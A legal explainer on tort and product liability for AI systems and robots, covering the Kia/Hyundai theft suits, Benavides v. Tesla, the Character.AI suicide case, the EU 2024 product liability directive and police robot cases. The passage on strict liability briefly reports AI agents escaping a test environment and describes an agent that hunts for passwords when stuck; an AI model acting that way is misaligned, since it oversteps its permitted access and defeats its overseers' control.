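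In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit allowed cities in Ohio and Wisconsin to continue their negligence claims against Kia and Hyundai, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities’ Negligence Claims* (2025). The Ninth Circuit also asked New York's highest court whether the carmakers owed a duty of care under that state's law, but the case settled in April 2026 before that court answered, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). Ohio law isn't entirely settled either. *Hyundai and Kia Theft Lawsuits Aren't Over* reports that a trial judge ruled that Ohio law bars negligence claims by five of the state's cities.

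People injured by the thieves' driving have sued too. In the Sixth Circuit's *Moshi et al. v. Kia Motors Am., Inc., et al* (2025), teenagers in stolen cars had killed one driver and badly injured another. Ohio courts had repeatedly held that owners who fail to secure their cars are not liable for a thief's bad driving. The judges decided, by two votes to one, that those rulings did not protect the manufacturers. Stites & Harbison's *Automakers Potentially Liable for Stolen Cars* explains that, in the majority's view, a jury could expect a sophisticated carmaker to know that thefts lead to crashes. Judge Eric Murphy disagreed and would have treated the thieves' negligence as an intervening cause.

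An English court might well agree with Murphy. In *Topp v London Country Bus* (1993), a company left a minibus unlocked with the key in it, and a thief drove off and killed a cyclist. The Court of Appeal held that the company owed the cyclist no duty. But the case for liability is stronger when a design decision is repeated across millions of cars than when a company forgets one bus.

These American rulings decided only whether the claims could continue, not whether the carmakers were liable. The companies have still paid a good deal in settlements. In December 2025 they settled with a large group of state attorneys general, and *Hyundai and Kia on the hook for $500 million-plus* (Dura, 2025) reported that the deal would include anti-theft repairs to millions of cars. Kansas City joined a separate national settlement in September 2026 for an undisclosed sum, according to *Kansas City Earns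 Kia Boyz Payout* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026). Insurers are still suing, and *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents* (Santiago, 2026) reports that they can now pursue the Korean parent companies in California.

### The hacked robot

In the "hacked" version of example A, the hacker is liable for battery, but the visitor may never find him. The practical defendant is the security firm, which had left the robot's factory password unchanged.

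Breach is easy to prove because changing a password takes minutes and the danger has been well known since at least 2016, when malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and other devices by trying common factory passwords. If the login records show that the hacker typed the factory password, the firm has only a weak argument that a determined hacker would have got in anyway, since a new password would have kept him out that evening.

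The visitor should win in England, and an American court would probably agree. The firm's best argument in England is that, as in *Topp*, it had no duty to protect the visitor from a stranger's crime. But the bus company in *Topp* had only left a vehicle by the road, while the security firm was operating a strong, remotely controlled machine among visitors, and part of its job was to keep the lobby safe. A password is meant to stop outsiders from giving the robot orders, so the firm was careless because it left the robot open to this kind of crime.

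The building's owner is probably not liable if it chose a competent firm and knew nothing about the password. The manufacturer and the software company may also have been careless if they gave every robot the same password and never made customers change it. Whether that also makes the robot a defective product is a separate question. In England, the visitor could collect full compensation from any liable company, and the companies could then divide the cost among themselves. Many American states make each defendant pay only its own share of the blame, and some let the jury assign a share to the hacker, who is unlikely to pay it. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* makes a defendant who failed to guard against a specific crime also responsible for the criminal's share, but not every state follows it.

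### Proving what went wrong inside the machine

If the robot's gripper simply closed on the visitor's arm, the visitor may not know why. Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, under a rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a window onto a passer-by, who did not have to show what the people inside had done wrong. The rule applies when the accident would not normally happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever caused it. It is unusual for a robot to break someone's arm, but a hidden fault can develop even in a carefully maintained machine. Several companies also shared control of this robot, which weakens the inference against each of them.

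Expert evidence may fill the gap. A&O Shearman describes how experts could rerun the AI with different inputs or safeguards to see whether the harm still happens. If the defendant carelessly failed to keep the records needed for such a test, a court may interpret the remaining evidence in the claimant's favour. The Court of Appeal did this in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), where an employer had never measured the noise that a sailor blamed for his deafness.

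Sometimes the evidence is complete but the usual "but for" test gives an absurd answer. Suppose the gripper closes whenever at least two of three sensors report that nothing is in the way. Three firms supplied the sensors, all were careless, and every sensor failed. Each firm can truthfully say that the arm would have broken even without its mistake. English law can then apply the principle of material contribution, which makes a careless party liable if it contributed significantly to the harm. According to Mishcon de Reya, the legal statement sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI.

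They also mention a more radical exception from *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002). Workers had developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and scientists could not determine whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. This exception would be harder to justify for an opaque AI. The judges knew that asbestos had caused the disease, whereas with AI it may be unclear whether anyone's carelessness contributed to the harm.

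### Treating AI like a tiger or a reservoir

Strict liability would avoid much of this difficulty because the victim would not have to prove carelessness. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from AI agents. According to an essay in Noema, a developer who takes all the standard precautions is unlikely to be liable even if someone gets around them to run a massive scam, and even if the developer's engineers expected the precautions to fail.

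The law on animals offers one model. *A different breed* (Harris, 2008) explains that under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species such as a tiger is strictly liable for the damage it does. The keeper of any other animal is strictly liable only under certain conditions. *Tort* (New Law Journal, 2008) summarises a decision that these can include a dangerous characteristic which the species normally shows only in particular circumstances. The keeper must also have known about that characteristic. An AI agent that behaves well until it gets stuck and then starts looking for passwords closely fits the description of such a characteristic. But the Act covers only animals, and courts cannot extend it to software by analogy.

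Another model is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner was liable although he had not known that the shafts connected to the mine. After AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) considered whether judges might adapt this rule. Such an agent is likely to do mischief if it escapes, and its opacity makes carelessness hard to prove. However, the article considers a new form of strict liability unlikely, because negligence can deal with most of the reported incidents and each incident makes the next one easier to foresee. The existing rule also covers only escapes from land and excludes personal injury, so it would not help the visitor in example A.

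American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) defines these as unusual activities that create a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. Selling a chatbot or running a cleaning robot is too common to qualify. Testing an AI's hacking ability with its safeguards switched off might be unusual enough, but the doctrine normally covers only physical harm, so it would not apply to stolen data.

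The best reason to extend strict liability is that it encourages companies to run fewer dangerous tests, while negligence only encourages them to run each test carefully. But it would also make a careful developer pay for accidents it could not have prevented, and might discourage tests that reveal dangers before a product is released. Strict liability would add little in the hacked version of example A, where the visitor can already prove that the firm was careless.

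### When the victim was careless too

If victims are partly to blame for their own injuries, English courts reduce their damages by whatever proportion seems fair, a rule called contributory negligence. In an example from the legal statement, someone follows a driving route planned by AI despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. According to A&O Shearman, the drafters think such reductions are more likely in commercial settings. Most American states have a similar rule, though many of them reject the claim entirely if the victim was mostly at fault. A few states reject it if the victim was at fault at all. A visitor who was just crossing the lobby would lose nothing under any of these rules, but one who put an arm in the gripper for a photograph could receive much less, or nothing in those few states.

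## Product liability for unsafe or insecure devices

Product liability is a form of strict liability that already applies to machines. If a defective product injures somebody, the manufacturer must pay even if the manufacturer was careful, so the victim does not have to find out which engineer made a mistake. The victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Both can be difficult to prove when software controls the product, and the two sides may disagree about whether the software counts as a product.

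The victim does not need to have bought the product. The visitor in example A can sue the robot's manufacturer as a bystander in England and in most American states. The security firm is not normally liable under these rules because it only uses the robot, but it may still be liable in negligence.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

American law distinguishes three kinds of defect, which the robot in example A can illustrate:

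- A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular unit that departs from the maker's own plan, such as a cracked sensor.
- A design defect is a danger in the plan itself, and so in every unit, such as a gripper with no limit on its force.
- A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about a danger that is not obvious, such as a sensor's inability to see black sleeves.

Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, because the maker's care is irrelevant once the claimant shows that the unit departed from its intended design. Claims about design and warnings are closer to negligence, since a court has to judge the maker's choices. A programming mistake is hard to classify. It resembles a manufacturing defect because nobody intended it, but it appears in every copy of the program, so a claimant will usually have to argue that the design was defective.

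Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, English law treats any of these devices as defective if it is not as safe as people generally are entitled to expect.

### Two tests for a bad design

American states use two main tests for design defects, and some states allow either. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The risk-utility test closely resembles Judge Hand's formula for negligence, except that the court judges the product rather than the maker's conduct.

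The choice of test can decide the case. Notice Registry, a court-records service, summarises a California appeal by Mallory Harcourt, who was hit by her new Tesla Model X after her toddler climbed in and started it. She lost because she had given up the risk-utility argument and relied only on the consumer-expectations test. The court held that ordinary consumers could not form expectations about how a car that complex would behave in such an unusual situation. The visitor in example A is better placed, since anyone would expect a patrol robot not to break a stranger's arm.

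### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using the driver-assistance system Autopilot, when he dropped his phone. He bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). He hit an SUV on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

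The claimants argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it could not handle, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. They lost a manufacturing-defect claim before trial because, as the law firm WSHB explains, they had no evidence that the car departed from Tesla's intended design.

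In June 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) allowed the plaintiffs' expert, Mary Cummings, to testify about the design. She pointed out that General Motors restricted its own system to controlled highways, and that federal investigators had recommended a similar restriction to Tesla. Tesla replied that it had followed industry standards, but in Florida that is evidence of a product's safety, not conclusive proof. Cummings also relied on Tesla's publicity, including the line "the car is driving itself" from a 2016 commercial. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for obstacles.

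Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, because McGee had his foot on the accelerator and was overriding the cruise control. This argument is strong against the claim about braking but weaker against the claim about unsuitable roads, since a competitor had already adopted the restriction. Without Autopilot, McGee would have known that he had to steer and watch the road himself, though he might still have reached for the phone on the floor.

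### How the jury divided the damages

In August 2025 the jury assessed the compensatory damages at $129 million, made up of $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Leon's estate. It found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. In Florida a defendant generally pays only its own share, so Tesla owes 33% of each sum:

- Leon's estate: $59 million × 0.33 = $19.5 million
- Angulo: $70 million × 0.33 = $23.1 million

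Tesla's share is about $42.6 million, and the claimants cannot collect McGee's $86.4 million share from Tesla. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which raised its total liability to nearly $243 million.

It mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and in most states a driver as much at fault as this one would have received no damages.

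Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Much of the dispute is about a Florida rule that limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Judge Bloom applied it to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that only Tesla's own share should count, and that the US Constitution may require an even lower figure. If the finding of liability and the compensatory damages stand, these are the main possibilities:

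| Decision on punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The award stands | $200.0 million | $242.6 million |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Limit of one times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.6 million |

The punitive award in the $243 million Autopilot verdict against Tesla looks more vulnerable than the finding of liability. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to let a claimant seek punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, partly because the system met industry standards. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier and his counterparts in Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the judgment, or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S.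 Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

The Chamber also argues that the verdict discourages innovation, because Tesla would have faced less risk if it had sold the car without driver assistance. This argument has some merit, but Tesla could also have reduced the risk by promising less, because a driver who doesn't expect the car to stop for obstacles has more reason to watch the road.

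### Whether software is a product

A Tesla is plainly a product, whatever software it contains. Whether standalone software is a product is more controversial, because American courts have traditionally applied strict liability to physical goods and not to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to choose which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. The court suggested that software might be treated differently when it fails to work as intended.

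The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company asked the court to dismiss the product claim, arguing that the chatbot was software, not a tangible good.

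Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss Garcia's suit in May 2025. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she held the app was a product for claims about flaws in its design, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" it conveyed. She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker because it had allegedly contributed technology to the underlying AI model.

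This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a book, because a chatbot's design affects every sentence it produces. A missing age check is clearly a design choice. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts also blame chatbots' humanlike manner and memory for personal details, which encourage users to form emotional bonds. But if a chatbot tells a violent user where to find a crowd, the victim will argue that a safety filter failed, and the company will respond that the chatbot only provided information.

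No court will decide the point in Garcia's case, because the defendants settled it and four others, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. According to Legal Newsline, Judge Conway confirmed the dismissal in an order of 7 January 2026. Few of the terms of the settlement are public. The ruling remains one trial judge's decision that the claim could go forward, and no jury decided whether the app was defective. The ruling is still influential. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes it as extending to AI the reasoning that courts have used in lawsuits over social media addiction.

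### Software in English law

The Consumer Protection Act defines a product as any goods or electricity, including a component of another product. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the July 2026 legal statement concludes that the Act typically covers AI only when it is part of a tangible product. The Act covers the robot in example A, including its software. It does not cover most standalone software, so Garcia probably could not have relied on it if she had sued in England.

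Oddly, what a claimant must prove can depend on how software is supplied. A patient harmed by faulty diagnostic software can claim without proving negligence if the software came with a medical scanner, but must prove it if the hospital runs the same software from a website. The Law Commission is reviewing the rules and could recommend removing this difference.

The Act also gives a producer a defence if the defect did not exist when the producer supplied the product. This suits a product that stays the same after sale, such as a toaster, better than a robot that receives new software every month. If an update two years later makes the robot grip too hard, the manufacturer can argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory. The visitor would then have to rely on negligence, or argue that the update was itself a defective product.

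### The new European directive

The EU has dealt with both problems in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853. It expressly treats software as a product, whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, and free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

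If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, a company that stores and ships the product may be liable. A distributor or online marketplace may be liable if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU.

As the European Parliament explains, the directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The European rules from 1985 still apply to a robot sold in November 2026, even if it breaks someone's arm in 2030, so the new directive will have little effect on robots already in use. The directive does not apply in England.

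EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. Missing the deadline would hurt victims, because a directive does not by itself allow one private party to sue another. Courts in a late country would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and some victims might have to claim compensation from the state instead. Member states can change little in the rules, though they can limit or remove the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

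### Updates, learning and hackers

Under the directive, a manufacturer remains responsible for a product as long as it can supply software updates. It cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was its own software, a bad update or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer that stops issuing updates has to pay for injuries that result from known security holes, although the directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates. The manufacturer is not liable on this ground if it supplied the update and the owner never installed it.

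A court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. For example, a robot might learn to grip harder because parcels keep slipping, and then crush someone's hand. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer can still argue that the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product would not have revealed the defect. That defence could matter a lot for AI, because even leading researchers often can't predict how a system will behave. But a developer that knows its system may do something dangerous will struggle to argue that the danger was undiscoverable just because it did not foresee the details.

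Poor cybersecurity can also make a product defective. When a hacker exploits the weakness, the manufacturer remains liable for the victim's entire loss, because a third party's act or omission does not reduce its liability. Negligence claims are less certain, since a stranger's crime may break the chain of causation.

In the hacked version of example A, the visitor would therefore have a good claim under the directive if the manufacturer had given every robot the same password and never made customers change it. The security firm's failure to change it would not help the manufacturer, because the firm is also a third party. A line in the manual telling customers to change the password would not help either, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. After paying the visitor, the manufacturer could try to recover some of the money from the firm under national law.

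### Getting evidence from the manufacturer

In the US, a claimant usually needs an expert to explain what went wrong in complicated software. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a woman who blamed a crash on her Tesla's touchscreen lost her case in New York before trial because she had no expert evidence that the screen was defective. Such experts are expensive, so suing may not be worthwhile for a person with a modest injury.

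The directive makes this easier. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that people can understand. The court can protect trade secrets, but the manufacturer cannot simply refuse. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, which can include a rule that it must keep logs
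- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. A further presumption, of defect, causation or both, helps claimants who still face excessive difficulty proving these points because the technology is complex. They need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and do not have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

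The last presumption will help claimants more in some countries than in others. Some European courts normally require something close to certainty, so a claimant who only has to show a likelihood gains a great deal. In Ireland, civil claimants already need to prove only that their case is more likely true than not, so the presumption may change little.

### Misuse and missing safety features

Manufacturers have to allow for predictable misuse, such as a driver getting distracted or a child pressing buttons. The directive's preamble gives both kinds of behaviour as examples. McGee's search for his phone was careless but predictable. The Chamber replies, correctly, that a manufacturer is not an insurer against everything a reckless customer might do. The practical question is whether a reasonable design would have prevented the misuse without making the product much worse for everyone else.

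It is harder to blame a deliberate crime on a product's design. A kitchen knife is not defective just because it can stab someone, since a knife that couldn't would be useless. But the robot in example A could probably patrol a lobby with a weaker gripper. If the guard orders it to break the visitor's arm, the visitor can argue that a cheap limit on its force would have prevented the injury. An American court might still decide that the guard's crime was the only legal cause.

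A manufacturer that fits a safety feature may escape liability if someone else removes it. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand was crushed when it went through. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, because the machine had been safe when it was sold. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), an employer had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The same court allowed a claim that the manufacturer should have warned users of the danger of using the grinder without it. Some other states make a manufacturer liable for harm caused by changes it could foresee.

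If the security firm in example A had hired a technician to break into the robot's software and remove a limit on its grip, the manufacturer would have a good defence. The defence would be much weaker if any customer could switch the limit off in an ordinary settings menu, because a court could then say that the manufacturer had designed the robot to work without it.

The directive leads to similar results. The original manufacturer is not liable if it shows that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless it authorised or consented to the change. Merely making a change technically possible does not count as consent. A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it to others becomes liable as its manufacturer, except for harm connected with parts it did not affect.

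### The faulty sensor in example A

In the last version of example A, the gripper closed because of a faulty sensor. Nobody committed a crime, and the visitor may be unable to prove negligence, but product liability fits the case well.

In the US, the visitor can claim for a manufacturing defect if this sensor differed from its intended design. If every sensor of the same model has the same fault, the claim is for a design defect. The visitor could also claim that the design of the robot as a whole was defective because it had no second sensor to check the first, or no limit on its force. The robot's manufacturer is liable for a defective part that it builds in, and the sensor's manufacturer may be liable as well.

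If the sensor broke in the accident, the visitor may not be able to identify the fault, but many American courts allow a jury to infer a defect from a malfunction. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, describes a man who was severely burned when his Ford Mustang exploded in a car park. Experts never established the cause, and another company had added a supercharger before he bought the car. A Florida appeals court still upheld a $103 million award against Ford, but largely because Ford had argued its appeal badly, so the decision is not strong authority on modified products.

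English courts can reason similarly. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), the handlebar of a mountain bike broke and its rider was injured. The Court of Appeal held that the judge could find the handlebar defective by ruling out the other explanation, without identifying the exact flaw. The visitor should therefore succeed under the Consumer Protection Act if the robot was fairly new and the firm had maintained it properly.

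The claim would be easiest under the new directive, if the robot reached the market after 9 December 2026. A gripper that closes on a passer-by without a command looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume a defect, and the manufacturer would have to show that something else caused the injury. The visitor could recover the full amount from the robot manufacturer or the sensor manufacturer, or from the software company if its program was defective too.

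The manufacturer has a defence if the sensor was sound when the robot was sold and a cleaner later knocked it out of place. The visitor would then have to sue the security firm for failing to notice that it had moved. If the robot is old, the claim against the manufacturer could also be too late, because most claims under both the Act and the directive expire ten years after the product reached the market.

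### Why most fraud victims cannot use these rules

Product liability covers injury and property damage, but generally not pure economic loss. The directive expressly excludes such loss, and American courts reach a similar result through the economic loss rule. The Consumer Protection Act covers death, injury, and loss of or damage to property, but only if the property is for private use. The stranger in example B lost $50,000 from a bank account and the company in example C lost a payment, so neither can recover the money through product liability.

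The company in example C would face two further obstacles. Only human beings can claim under the directive, and the voice program may not have been defective, because it worked exactly as its seller advertised. An individual who developed a recognised psychiatric illness after a similar fraud could in principle claim for the illness if a defective program had caused it, but not for the stolen money.

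The directive also covers some losses of data. If a defective AI agent deletes someone's family photographs, the owner can recover the cost of restoring them. The directive does not cover the destruction of data used even partly for work, or leaks of personal data, for which other laws provide compensation.

It is less clear whether these laws cover thefts of physical things. Suppose a burglar uses his phone to open an insecure smart lock and takes a necklace. The English Act covers "loss of" property as well as damage to it, so the owner could argue that it includes theft. The directive mentions only damage to property and its destruction, and a stolen necklace may be undamaged.

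## Devices used by the police

When police injure somebody with a robot, they can often raise defences that a supermarket cannot. Officers have legal powers to detain people and use force, and an immunity may protect an official or a government from a claim that would otherwise succeed. These rules protect people and public bodies, mostly for acts within their authority, and police markings on a robot do not by themselves protect anyone from liability.

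Suppose the robot in example A belongs to a city police department and carries its markings. In one version, the visitor has just stabbed someone in the lobby and is still holding the knife. An officer orders the robot to seize the visitor's arm, and the bone breaks. If the force was reasonable, the officer has done nothing wrong and needs no immunity.

If an officer instead has the robot hold the visitor while the officer's friend takes the visitor's wallet, that is robbery, and being a police officer is no defence.

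In the last version, an outsider hijacks the robot and orders the attack. The hacker has no police powers, so they are as liable as if the robot belonged to a shop. The police did not order the attack, but they may have been careless about security.

### Acting under colour of law

An American victim's main federal claim against local police is under section 1983 of title 42 of the US Code, which lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. The official must have acted under colour of law, which means using or misusing the power of public office. In *Monroe v. Pape* (1961), Chicago officers allegedly burst into a family's home without a warrant and made the parents stand naked while the officers ransacked it. The Supreme Court held that the officers could have acted under colour of law even though state law forbade such conduct.

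The officer in the robbery version therefore cannot defeat the claim by arguing that robbery is not police work. The officer has probably misused public power, because only police staff can log in to the robot and its markings give the visitor a reason to submit to it. An officer who robs a neighbour with a privately owned drone, without mentioning the police, has probably not misused public power.

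The hacker does not act under colour of law, because the hacker has no public power to misuse and pretending to have it is not enough. That would change if an officer had given the hacker the password and joined in the plan, because private people can act under colour of law when they act jointly with officials.

### When a robot's grip is a seizure

Most claims about excessive police force rely on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The victim must first prove a seizure. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), police had allegedly put a lorry across an unlit road behind a bend, and a fleeing driver hit it and died. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this could be a seizure, because the police had stopped him "through means intentionally applied". *Officer Intent and Excessive Force* (Preis, 2025) explains that it did not matter whether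 the police had hoped he would brake in time. The Court said there would be no seizure if a parked police car slipped its brake and pinned a passer-by against a wall, even if the passer-by turned out to be a wanted murderer.

If a faulty sensor makes a patrol robot's gripper close on a visitor, a Fourth Amendment claim would probably fail because nobody meant to stop the visitor. The Supreme Court gave a similar example in *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), in which a parked police car slips its brake and pins a passerby. The visitor could still sue the robot's manufacturer over the defect. The law might have developed differently, as four justices in *Brower* thought unintentional seizures could also violate the Constitution, according to Coleman (1989) in *Legal Commentary*.

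The answer is less clear if an officer orders the robot to hold the visitor gently and it crushes the visitor's arm. Under *Brower*, police seize a suspect if they mean only to club him with a gun but accidentally shoot him. But in *Sacramento v. Lewis* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court found no seizure when an officer chasing a motorcycle accidentally ran over a teenager who had fallen off it.

Preis considers these decisions hard to reconcile, and lower courts have disagreed about similar accidents. In *Stamps v. Town of Framingham* (2016), an officer kept his finger on the trigger of a rifle pointed at a 68-year-old man on the floor, and the rifle fired. The court treated the man's death as a seizure. In *Clark v. Buchko* (1996), a shotgun went off when a man on the floor raised himself against it, and the court found no seizure. Courts have also disagreed about cases in which an officer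 reached for a less dangerous weapon and picked up a deadly one by mistake.

A robot that grips a visitor too hard seems closest to the gun used as a club, because the officer chose to use the robot to hold the visitor, and it did.

Robots that choose their own targets could lead courts to treat equally innocent and equally injured people differently. If facial recognition software wrongly identifies a visitor as a wanted man, and an officer tells the robot to hold the visitor, that is a seizure because the officer meant to stop that person. If the officer instead sends the robot after a suspect and it grabs the visitor standing beside him, most courts would find no seizure.

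If there was no seizure, the victim can still argue that the police violated the right to due process. That claim is much harder to win, because the conduct must shock the conscience, and carelessness does not meet that standard.

### Reasonable force after *Barnes v. Felix*

If there was a seizure, the court asks whether a reasonable officer on the scene would have considered the force justified. The officer's motives do not matter. Deadly force generally requires a threat of death or serious injury to the officer or someone else.

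In April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid road tolls. Barnes started to drive away. Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill, fired into the car about two seconds later and killed Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). It held that courts must consider all the relevant circumstances, including what happened earlier, although the moment of the shooting will often matter most. The Court did not decide whether officers' own role in creating the danger counts against them.

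Milburn reports in *Looking Beyond the Moment of Threat* that, after the decision, the appeals court considered the whole encounter and again ruled for Felix and against Barnes's family, because the driver's flight had left Felix with "only bad options".

*Barnes* could matter more when police use a robot, because the most important decisions may come well before the injury. A court can ask why the department sent a robot with such a strong gripper into a crowded lobby, and what the operator saw on camera in the previous ten minutes. An operator at a desk will also find it harder to claim that every option was bad, since stopping the robot and waiting is often safe. *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* argues that courts should go further and give substantial weight to whether a human was involved in the decision at all.

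### Qualified immunity and new devices

An officer who used unreasonable force may not have to pay damages, because qualified immunity protects officials from such claims unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. In practice, showing that a right was clearly established usually requires an earlier decision on very similar facts.

Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, in *Regulating Police Robots*, give the example of *Baxter v. Bracey* (2018), in which police released a dog on a man who was sitting with his arms raised. An earlier case had established that police could not release a dog on a suspect who was lying down, but the court did not consider that case similar enough. Isaacs and colleagues expect the same problem with robots, because every new sensor, weapon or degree of autonomy gives an officer another way to distinguish earlier cases. They think victims may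 sue manufacturers instead.

Qualified immunity is an obstacle to suing police officers, but using a new device does not by itself entitle an officer to it. *The Use of Killer Robots By Police* (Stanley, 2016) argues that it generally makes no legal difference whether an officer kills with a robot, a gun or a fist. In *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002), a case about prison guards who handcuffed a man to a post in the sun for seven hours, the Supreme Court held that officials can have fair warning that their conduct is unlawful even in novel circumstances. Breaking the arm of someone who is standing quietly in a lobby is as plainly unlawful with a robot as with a baton. Immunity is more likely to protect an officer in a borderline case, such as one about how long to negotiate before ordering the robot to use force.

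Qualified immunity can protect officers accused of stealing. In *Jessop v. City of Fresno* (2019), two men alleged that police stole more than $225,000 in cash and rare coins while carrying out a search warrant. A federal appeals court granted the officers immunity from the constitutional claim because no earlier decision had clearly established that stealing property seized under a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment. The officer in the robbery version has a weaker case for immunity because, unlike the Fresno officers, that officer had no warrant. Qualified immunity also would not protect the officer from criminal prosecution.

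### When the city has to pay

Cities do not have qualified immunity, but section 1983 does not make them vicariously liable for what their officers do. Since *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a claimant has had to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. The Supreme Court repeated this rule in 1997.

A written rule that let officers use the robot's full grip on anyone who disobeyed an order would be a policy. A single decision can also be a policy if the official who made it had final authority over the matter. Poor training counts as a policy only if the city was deliberately indifferent to people's rights, which claimants usually prove by showing that the city ignored a pattern of similar violations.

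This test is hard to meet, which can leave a victim with a judgment that nobody can pay. In September 2018 Amber Guyger, an off-duty Dallas police officer, shot Botham Jean dead in his own flat. Courthouse News reports that she had mistaken it for hers. She was convicted of murder. Jean's family also sued the city, arguing that better training could have prevented his death. CBS News' *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Dallas over man shot by officer* reports that a federal judge dismissed the city from the case, which made a large settlement unlikely. In 2024 a jury awarded the family nearly $100 million against Guyger alone.

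Claimants may find it easier to identify a policy on armed robots than on ordinary policing, because armed robots attract public debate. In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances, then reversed the decision after public backlash. If the policy had stayed in force and led to an unlawful killing, the victim's family could have cited the vote as evidence of the policy.

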